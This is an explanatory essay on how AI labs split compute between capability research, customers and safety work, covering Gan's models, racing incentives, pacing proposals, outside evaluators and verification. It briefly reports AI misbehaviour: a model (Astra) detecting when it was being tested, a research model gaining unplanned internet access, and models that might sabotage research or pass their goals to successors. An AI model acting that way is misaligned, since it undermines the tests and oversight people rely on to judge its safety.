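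Similar complaints are easy to find among capability researchers, including senior people who left Google and OpenAI. A safety team's complaint therefore shows that a particular project needed more chips, but not that the project deserved them or that safety research had a worse shortage than other research. Records of queue times and budget use would be better evidence. If safety jobs wait much longer than capability jobs of the same size, or if safety teams regularly use up their budgets while other teams don't, the shortage is probably real.

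It would also help to know how much more a safety team would learn with twice the compute. The formula for AI research as a whole, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, implies that doubling compute alone speeds up progress by 37 percent. Safety research may depend more on people. With invented exponents of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute, doubling compute would speed up progress by only 15 percent, while doubling labour would speed it up by 74 percent. There is no good estimate of the exponents for safety research, and they must differ a lot between a theorist and someone who trains large models.

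AI agents make the distinction between labour and compute less clear, because a lab can add research labour by using more chips to run agents. The nine agents outperformed two skilled people and cost about as much as running 100 chips for three days. If agents can do most safety research this well, a shortage of people becomes a shortage of compute, and Anthropic's 12 percent figure for AI-run research matters more than it does now.

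The agents could tell when an idea had worked, however, because their task had a score, and many questions in safety research have no such score. An agent might report that a new model isn't hiding anything, but people would still have to check its reasoning, especially if the agent runs on a similar model that could have the same flaw. With extra chips, agents would produce more of these reports, but only a few people are able to judge them.

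## Should extra compute for safety come from customers or from capability research?

New chips can take a year or more to arrive, so a lab that wants to give its safety researchers more compute soon has to take it from customers or from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks which choice would reduce the risk of catastrophe more for the same loss to customers. The answer depends on several quantities that nobody knows well, but the paper's model helps show which of them matter.

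### How the model works

Gan imagines a single lab during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the engineering side of AI research by itself and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. The lab divides its compute between capability research (x), safety research (s) and serving customers (i, for inference), and the shares add up to one:

x + s + i = 1

At full speed, the lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers, and the period lasts 18 months. Gan then adds a regulator, who can change the split to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. The regulator can't take more than a set amount of service away from customers, and can't delay any stage of progress by more than 12 months, because a rival might then overtake the lab.

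The speed of progress depends on how much compute goes to capability research:

speed of progress = φ × (xK)^ε

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ measures how useful the lab's own models are for research and rises tenfold over the period. The exponent ε determines how strongly progress responds to compute. Gan sets it at 1/2, so doubling research compute makes progress about 1.41 times as fast.

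In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge, S, which lowers the danger at every later moment by multiplying it by e^(−S). With 5 percent of compute, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts later danger by almost two thirds. Extra compute has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent speeds up learning by only 36 percent, partly because Gan assumes that half of the learning at the 5 percent level needs no compute of its own. For example, a lab can learn by watching the models it already has in use.

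Some of the danger grows with time, since a dangerous model has more chances to do harm the longer the lab uses it. The rest comes from each step up in capability, because nobody knows a new model's properties in advance. Slowing capability research increases only the first kind of danger, and it gives safety researchers more time to prepare for both.

### What happens if the lab halves its capability research?

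Suppose the lab cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute. With the same models and total compute, it progresses at 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of its former speed. If its compute stayed constant, 18 months of progress at the old speed would take 18 × √2, or about 25.5 months.

But the lab's compute doubles every six months, and progress depends on the square root of compute, so the research speed from a fixed share of compute doubles every year. The total research done after t months is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which is 1.83 after 18 months. At 71 percent of the speed, the lab must work until this figure reaches 1.83 × √2, or 2.59, which takes 22.1 months. The delay is only 4.1 months because the slower lab does more of its work late in the period, when it has more chips.

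With Gan's numbers, the extra learning time helps more than living longer with dangerous models hurts. Moving a point of compute to safety therefore reduces danger about 25 percent more if the compute comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

### How much safety can customers pay for?

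Gan assumes the value of the service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so the last chips customers receive are worth less than the first. In the main example, customers can lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. Their share of compute can then fall from 45 percent to 45 × (1 − 0.115)², or 35.2 percent. Safety research gets the difference, which raises its share to 14.8 percent, while capability research stays on schedule. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

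Spending the safety compute early lowers the risk further with the same loss to customers. One plan gives safety 25.8 percent of compute for roughly the first year and 5 percent after that, which brings the risk down to 52.1 percent. A twelve-stage plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety and brings the risk down to 51 percent. Early safety research works better because it protects against nearly all of the later danger. A large share of compute also takes fewer chips early on, because the lab is still small. At the start, 25.8 percent of its chips is about as many as 6.5 percent a year later.

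OpenAI's Superalignment team worried that most of its compute would arrive in the final year. In Gan's model, that schedule would be a poor way to keep a safety promise, though 2023 was probably too early to count as part of a takeoff period.

### The 63.5 percent threshold

Taking compute from capability research also affects customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research gives up when the period ends. In the model, the lab has no further use for capability research at that point, so customers could get as much as 95 percent of its compute. Whether this is worth waiting for depends on how much of the compute can serve them, since hardware built for training may not suit their requests.

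The break-even point is 63.5 percent. If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the period ends, delay costs them a lot, and extra safety compute should come from their share now. If they could use less, it should come at least partly from capability research. The table shows how much danger the lab avoids for each unit of service that customers lose:

| Where a little more safety compute comes from | Customers can use all the freed chips | Customers can use none of them |
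|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

With the 11.5 percent limit, where the extra compute comes from matters much less than when it is spent. The best twelve-stage plan that can also cut capability research reduces the risk by at most another 0.9 percentage points, whereas spending early instead of evenly reduces it by 6.7 points.

The source of the extra compute matters more when customers give up more. Once customers have lost about 30 percent of the value of their service, they have only 22 percent of the compute left, and each further cut greatly reduces that value. Taking compute from capability research then does less harm, even if customers could use every freed chip. With a limit of 69 percent, also cutting capability research lowers the risk from 30 to 21 percent.

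### Why a large research share changes the answer

Gan also finds that the answer depends on capability research's share of compute. When that share is above 64 percent, taking compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers, however many chips customers could use later. This threshold is separate from the 63.5 percent one, which concerns what customers could use afterwards. When research's share is below 42 percent, taking compute from customers does less harm, even if they couldn't use any of the freed chips. Taking one percentage point from a 50 percent research share cuts research by 2 percent and delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, while taking one from a 65 percent share cuts it by 1.5 percent and causes a delay of 0.09 months. Customers also have less compute when research has a larger share, so losing a point affects them more.

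Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund more safety work by trimming capability research, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and safety research. Without them, the minimum is about 62 percent, so the true share could be above or below 64 percent.

The shares also change quickly. OpenAI's R&D share in 2024 would have pointed to capability research as the source. By 2025 that share had fallen to about half, and at that level the answer depends on how many of the freed chips customers could use. A lab would have trouble basing a multi-year promise on a test whose result can change within a year.

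### Which results survive different assumptions?

The 75 percent risk and the 18-month period come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, rules that cap each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause in which safety research continues, and uses it to calculate how productive safety research is. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the calculation relies on one group's judgement.

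Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent risk, the probability that another forecasting group, Samotsvety, gave for a takeover by AI by 2100. The next table includes this case and two lower ones:

| | Assumed risk 75% | Assumed risk 25% | Assumed risk 10% | Assumed risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8% for safety throughout, paid for by customers | 57.7% | 16.3% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Twelve-stage plan with early spending | 51.0% | 13.8% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

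The threshold stays at 63.5 percent in all four cases. Changing the assumed risk multiplies every danger in the model by the same factor, so it doesn't change which source is better to take compute from. People who disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is could still agree on where the compute should come from, if they agreed on everything else.

Other assumptions matter more. In this table, a threshold above 95 percent means that capability research is always the cheaper source, and one below 45 percent means that customers always are:

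| Changed assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |
| Danger continues after the period ends | At most 66.2% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute of its own | 116% |
| Extra compute loses value to customers faster (power of 1/4) | 240% |
| Extra compute loses value to customers more slowly (power of 3/4) | 43% |

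The weakest part of the argument is probably its assumption about how much customers value extra compute, because different reasonable assumptions lead to opposite answers. Gan cites estimates of how customers respond to prices, which imply that the value of extra compute falls quickly as customers get more of it. That would favour cutting capability research. But the estimates cover only short-run responses, and customers may find more uses for cheap AI over time.

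The exponent ε could also reverse the answer, but only if it is far from 1/2. The answer is always capability research when ε is below 0.31 and always customers when it is above 0.85. The compute exponent of 0.45 that Barlark attributes to Ryan Greenblatt is between these thresholds, but it comes from a different model.

Even a robust answer about where the extra compute should come from doesn't guarantee that the plan will work. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes and the underlying dangers are unchanged, the risk at full speed is 97.9 percent, and giving safety 14.5 percent of compute lowers it only to 96.8 percent. If the danger continues at the same level after the period ends, the same plan reduces the risk from 99.98 to 99.25 percent. Gan's main results depend on the optimistic assumption that the danger stops once AI surpasses the best experts, perhaps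 because such an AI, still under control, can help make its successors safe.

### Safety work that also improves capability

Gan's main results also rest on the assumption that safety research doesn't make models more capable. To test this, Gan counts every five points of compute used for safety as one extra point of capability research. Raising the safety share to 14.5 percent with compute taken from customers then speeds up capability research by about 2 percent, and the period ends roughly six days early. The risk is slightly higher, at 58.7 percent instead of 58.1.

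The side effect matters more when the regulator has to choose a fixed share in advance. Better models reach customers sooner, so customers lose less than expected, and the regulator could have moved more compute to safety within the same limit. Knowing this would have let the regulator reduce the risk by another 5.4 points. In the ten versions of the model without the side effect, knowing in advance how safety research works would have improved the plan by at most 0.15 points. These tests suggest that a lab setting a fixed share should first find out how much its safety work helps capability.

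A lab that keeps the commercial benefits of its research but bears only part of the harm from its models also has a reason to choose the wrong safety projects. For example, it might be considering two studies that cost $1 million each. One makes a coding model cheat less, which prevents $2 million of expected harm and brings in $900,000 of sales. The other looks for hidden goals in the model, which prevents $8 million of expected harm and brings in no sales. If the lab would bear a tenth of any harm, the first study is worth $1.1 million to it and the second only $800,000, so it funds only the first, although the second prevents four times as much harm.

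Customers can correct some of this. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition between those businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. This incentive works best for harms that customers notice and pay for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have weaker reasons to prevent harms that are delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace, and many possible victims are not customers.

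### The labs' case for combining safety and capability work

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that safety research needs very capable models. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, because its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It also said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. To check whether the ratio is increasing, OpenAI would have to measure the two kinds of progress separately, at least roughly.

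Anthropic gave more detailed reasons in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It expected some serious problems to appear only in very capable systems. It also said that some safety methods work only on large models, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers, and that researchers need to see how a method changes as models grow. Anthropic admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off, since research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

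Anthropic also defended reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as real safety research even though it makes money. It argued that later safety methods were built on it, and that evidence that safety work makes models more valuable may persuade other developers to invest in it. The cheating study in the invented example shows this benefit of a commercial motive, since the lab funds the study because of the sales it brings.

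*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more recent case. OpenAI staff with limited access to a model that could work on its own for long periods ran into failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that safety researchers should be able to study a lab's strongest model, but weaker evidence for building such models sooner, because the failures came from the new model.

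*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, an analysis on LessWrong, tests the labs' claim against published research. It used an AI model to score 477 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. Only 2.7 percent needed a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to reach their main result. Stronger models helped with another 32.9 percent, and 64.4 percent used weaker models or none. The share that needed frontier models was highest in research on controlling and monitoring AI, at 8.9 percent. Among the most cited work overall, it was 7.3 percent.

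These numbers are evidence against the strongest version of the labs' argument. But a model well behind the frontier in 2025 was still better than anything available in 2021, so the research may have depended on earlier progress in capability. The data provide some evidence of this, since the share of work that used weaker models or none fell from 88 percent before 2023 to 61 percent in 2023, when good chat models had become available. The scores also cover only published work, and labs may keep some of their research on unreleased models private.

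Gan's advice to spend early could be wrong if the labs are right that safety research becomes much more productive as models improve. Gan calculates that safety compute should fall relative to customers' compute over the period unless safety research becomes at least 3.2 times as productive by the end. Even then, the increase would have to come quickly enough to make up for the danger the lab has already faced. Nobody knows whether such a large improvement is realistic, though AI agents that do safety research might provide it.

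### Why competing labs may spend too little on safety

Gan's regulator wants to reduce risk, while a lab's leaders also want to win. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and split it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and a disaster wipes out the prize and hurts everyone. They write safety as:

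safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here "safety" is the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. A is how productive safety work is, α is how well that work scales with compute, and θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Performance rises with performance compute raised to the power β.

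Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, so safety's share stays the same. If θ is 1.5, safety changes by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 1.5 × 0.5), or 0.84, and the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 80 to 77 percent. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises from 80 to 83 percent. A lab that keeps a fixed percentage of its compute for safety can therefore become more dangerous as it grows. Today's high chip prices could be good or bad for safety, because in the model, with identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

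Jensen and colleagues solved the model on a computer for many sets of values but didn't prove their claims in general. They also point out that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does, so it's hard to say which case applies to real labs.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when a fixed amount of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from the result. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do this "because other firms are racing", since a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part.

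An invented example shows how this can happen. Six equal firms compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and there is a 30 percent chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe that costs each firm $100 billion. A firm in the race expects to lose about $18 billion (0.7 × 100/6 − 0.3 × 100). If it drops out and the others continue with the same risk, it expects to lose $30 billion. All six would be better off if nobody raced, but each one expects to lose less by staying in.

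A little experimental evidence points the same way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified race made more unsafe choices when they were behind. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and found it while exploring the data. The players risked only their own payoff, whereas a real lab's mistakes could hurt other people.

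A racing lab has one reason to take safety compute from customers, which is to keep its capability research on schedule. But revenue from customers pays for the next chips, and Gan's model leaves revenue out. In the model's main example, customers lose about 22 percent of their compute. If Anthropic had made the same cut in the first half of 2026 and its sales had fallen in proportion, it would have lost about $3.5 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue. Anthropic might have recovered some of this by raising prices, since its customers wanted more compute than it had.

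In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan replaces the 12-month deadline with competition among three labs. Each lab chooses how much compute to put into capability research, and they finish the takeoff period in 18 months. If they all had to use the same research share, set in their joint interest, they would take 69 months. Gan adjusts the strength of the competition until the racing labs choose a 50 percent research share, so the model isn't evidence that real labs compete this hard.

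Requiring all three labs to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent. The joint research share lowers it to 4.1 percent. If one lab slows down on its own, its rivals only partly match the slowdown, and the risk falls by much less.

This seems to contradict the allocation paper, where cutting capability research added less than one point to what could be achieved by taking compute from customers. The two papers put different limits on delay. In the allocation paper, the regulator has to protect customers from losing much service and can't delay progress by more than a year. The racing paper ignores customers' losses and sets no limit on delay, so the labs can slow down for years. Whether compute for safety should come from capability research therefore depends heavily on how long a delay customers and governments would accept.

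## What rules could protect compute for safety, and who could check them?

In 2023 OpenAI promised safety research 20 percent of the compute it had secured, but it didn't explain how to calculate the share or assign anyone to check it. Later proposals try to specify a quantity that outsiders could verify, such as a share of compute, the age of the models a lab uses for research, or a monthly level of risk. However, the quantities that are easiest to verify guarantee the least about safety.

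### What each proposal would fix

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading AI researchers argued that at least a third of AI R&D spending should go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Safety took about 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week Anthropic measured, so a third of that compute would be more than five times as much. But spending also includes salaries, so a lab could meet the target by hiring many safety researchers and still leave them short of chips.

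In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter about "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four ways the government could pace AI, which the group had worked on for less than a week.

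The simplest rule is a temporary pause, during which labs would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The government could then replace the pause with required minimum shares, called compute floors. In the group's example, customers get at least 70 percent of a lab's compute and published safety research gets 25 percent, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. This would be a drastic change for Anthropic, which in the first half of 2026 used at most about 34 percent of its compute budget on customers, even counting free users, and perhaps 4 percent on safety. The group would therefore start the safety floor at about 5 percent, so that labs could do little harm even if they used all of it for capability research, and raise it once the rule seemed to work.

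Instead of adopting the floors, a lab could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before the lab's own researchers could use it to build the next one. It would also take longer for the models used in research to become capable enough to sabotage it or pass on their own goals to their successors.

The group would prefer a rule that limits risk directly, if the government could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 percent. The group admits that this risk is enormous compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per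 flight-hour that aviation regulators allow.

Dario Amodei's proposals concern access and timing more than shares of compute. In September 2026 he suggested three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Labs would admit outside evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek a wider agreement.

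He then proposed principles for a law on 30 November, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Labs would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. They would also have to accept outside tests and embedded evaluators, and the government could block a model that failed to meet safety standards for its level of capability. After a large jump in capability, a lab would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one.

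The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a rule that would take effect only when automated AI research passes a danger threshold. The government would then encourage labs to shift compute and staff to serving customers, developing new applications or doing research that makes further automation safer.

| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves free | What an outsider must observe |
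|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third of R&D budgets for safety and ethical use | How much of that money buys compute | Budgets, and which work counts |
| AI Futures Project: pause | No compute for improving models | Service to customers | That no chips train or improve models |
| Same group: floors | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | The other 5%, and the level of risk | Whom the chips serve, and whether the safety work is public |
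| Same group: nine-month lag | Minimum age of models used in AI research | The split of compute | Which model does which work |
| Same group: risk limit | At most 1% a month per company | Compute, methods and pace | The risk, through assessors' estimates |
| Institute for Progress | A shift of resources above a threshold | Everything below the threshold | Whether a lab has passed it, and where the resources go |
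| Amodei: 60-to-90-day wait | A delay before a new model helps build the next | The split of compute, and research with older models | When training ended, and what staff do with the new model |
| Amodei: tests and evaluators | Access, tests and the power to block a model | The split of compute | Test results and daily practice inside the lab |

### A fixed share or a fixed risk

A rule that fixes shares of compute makes the pace of progress predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, while a risk limit does the opposite. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows why, using the same takeoff period as the paper on where safety compute should come from.

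In the model, the speed of capability research depends on its compute and on how good the lab's models are, but not on what safety research has achieved. So if a rule fixes the shares of compute, each level of capability arrives on the same date whether or not safety research is working. Gan's version of the floors cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute and gives safety 25 percent. With the same models and total compute, capability research is then √(50/7.7), or about 2.5, times slower. The period grows from 18 months to 30, rather than to 2.5 times its length (46 months), because the lab's compute keeps doubling every six months.

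The regulator would know that date in advance, but not how safe the models would be. If safety research achieves nothing, the floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. Under ten different assumptions about how safety research might work, the floors lower that chance by 15 to 71 percentage points.

Under a risk limit, whenever the danger reaches the limit, the lab slows down and moves the freed compute to safety research. The length of the delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan sets the limit so that the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's example implies. The delay is 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

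Gan also works out when a government could promise both a risk limit and a maximum delay of 12 months. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Safety research would have to halve that danger 5.8 times, and each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the lab uses all its compute for it. The total is at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, 30 months isn't enough and no rule would let the government keep both promises. That productivity is unknown, so a government can't yet know whether it could keep them.

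A monthly risk limit can also allow a high total risk. If the combined risk from all three companies stayed exactly at Gan's limit of 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The simulated risk is much lower because the early models' risk is well below the limit.

### What labs have done voluntarily

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company had already stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August.

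A pause gives a lab time for tests but doesn't oblige it to act on the results. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes tests of OpenAI's Astra model, which could detect about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the main training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

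Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the AI Futures Project's response to Amodei, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments would continue during the delay, so the January run could presumably use better methods than a November run. Amodei may still be right that the delay would hurt Anthropic, since six weeks matters a lot to a company trying to stay ahead of its competitors.

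Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's S-1, in which the company told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences.

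Anthropic is also trying out a shorter version of the wait that Amodei wants in law. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable, though safety and security researchers can use it. That is about 5 percent of the nine months in the AI Futures Project's example. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei writes in his essay that an evaluator could judge which work counts as capability research, but he doesn't mention anyone checking that Anthropic waits the 14 days or publishing a log.

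Moving staff to safety research may help it more than the delay does. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved several dozen technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, and is moving more than 100 others. If safety's share of compute doesn't grow with the number of researchers, each researcher will have less compute.

### What chip records and cloud providers can show

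The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that even developers find many properties of their models difficult to verify, and identifies compute as one of the most promising alternatives to check. Chips are physical objects that someone has to buy, house and power. Summarizing earlier research, Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, and that monitoring the chips can verify compliance with rules about large training runs.

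A large training run is hard to disguise because thousands of chips exchange results constantly for weeks, whereas chips that serve customers mostly handle separate requests. Records of this traffic could show whether a lab was keeping to a pause on large runs, though a small experiment would be much easier to miss.

A floor on compute for customers is harder to check because reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference. A lab could have an outside company run its model on practice questions, grade the answers and send them back as training data, then count this as customer use. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors would need extensive access inside the lab to confirm that the customers were genuine. The group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were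 harsh.

### Why relabelled work is hard to detect

A safety floor requires someone to know what each job is for. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips, uses 400 of them for safety, and has to raise this to 2,500. It could relabel 2,100 chips' worth of existing work as safety instead of starting new safety projects. One team may be training two small models to test whether removing instructions for making weapons makes a model safer, while another trains two to test whether a data filter makes a model better at coding. For both jobs, the cloud provider would see the same number of chips, running for the same time, with the same traffic between them.

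An auditor who can read the code and talk to the researchers could tell these two jobs apart. Many other jobs serve both aims, and the lab knows far more about them than the auditor does.

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these arguments by requiring labs to publish the code and results from everything they run on the compute reserved for safety. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay for the chips and share the benefits with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the work was public. The group would allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals how a model is built, and auditors could approve others.

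Publication could make the safety research worse, though. A lab that doesn't want to reveal its best methods may keep them out of its safety experiments, which would then cover systems unlike the ones it uses. The group acknowledges this problem and suggests that the research could instead stay private while auditors estimate how much the lab gains from any capability insights.

Neither version ensures that the research is good. Researchers at Ai2 kept their GPUs by running jobs that did nothing, and a lab required to use a quarter of its chips for safety could do something similar, such as repeating a small test thousands of times and publishing the results. To prevent this, someone would have to judge whether the experiments were worth running, which would bring back some of the discretion that publication was meant to remove.

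### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators with employee-level access could check some things that chip records can't show. Anthropic gave six METR staff this access in October 2026. According to its post *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. With the right records, the evaluators could compare a sample of jobs with the labels behind Anthropic's 6 percent estimate. Readers may not see all the evidence, as happened with METR's last report on Anthropic.

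OpenAI's four evaluators have narrower access, limited to what each agreed assessment needs. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

If these agreements satisfy the White House Accord of September 2026, as OpenAI suggests, the accord doesn't require the employee-level access that Altman had promised. It also lets a lab agree to assessments that, like Apollo's, don't cover how much compute its safety researchers get. Such an accord could help outsiders learn whether a model is dangerous without protecting any compute for safety research.

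Evaluators also need to be independent of the labs they assess. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would require a lab to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. The framework would also use a rating and assignment system to stop labs from picking the most lenient evaluator. But there are few candidates so far. *ModelTalk*, from the podcast ChinaTalk, refers to METR's "monopoly on trust".

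The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the broader complaint that OpenAI, in its June proposal, described in detail how federal law would override state law but said much less about how to measure models, where to set thresholds and who would assess them. Most of that still has to be built, largely by policymakers.

A risk limit would depend most on these missing institutions. Its assessors would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, while companies lobbied them for a lower estimate. The AI Futures Project also warns that a hostile government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors are harder to abuse this way because the same percentages apply to every frontier lab.

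### Objections to slowing down

Fist and Khan acknowledge in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slower AI progress could delay new medicines and other benefits. They would prepare the tools now and choose policies that do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. A limit on new models might not hurt existing customers much. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using the AI they already have, and the 70 percent floor would give Anthropic's customers about twice their present share of its compute.

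Customers could lose much more under strict limits on both risk and delay. In one of Gan's plans, a lab does only safety research for 12 months. Its total compute has quadrupled by then, so it can repeat its original research schedule with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent and use the rest for safety. Customers get no service for 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, because later services are worth much more. If safety research is 0.69 times as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. A company with Anthropic's expenses probably couldn't survive 30 months without sales.

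Competition is a stronger objection to voluntary restraint than to a law that binds every US lab. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Amodei wants labs to coordinate but says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

A US law still wouldn't bind Chinese labs. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying them. The US could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China got too close. Theft is another reason not to rush, because if a lab can't protect its most capable model, China may get it soon after the lab does.

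Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, so it probably requires an international agreement. The AI Futures Project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US is serious. Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's milder September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

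Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic can afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a long wait, while a smaller lab trying to catch up would have to pay for them with far less money. It also cites a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules.

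Amodei's November essay is less favourable to Anthropic than that draft. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obey the regulations. His rules would also apply only to labs at or near the frontier, which exempts small start-ups but not a lab about to catch up with Anthropic.

A compute floor could hurt newcomers too. Z.ai spent only about 5 percent of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2025, because it had so few. A lab like that couldn't meet a 70 percent floor without leaving most of its chips idle or giving its service away. The government would have to exempt small labs and decide when a lab had grown too large to qualify.

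### Bills in Congress

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling how labs use compute. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could force a lab to move chips out of capability research, though not necessarily into safety work. It would also put government evaluators inside the companies. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

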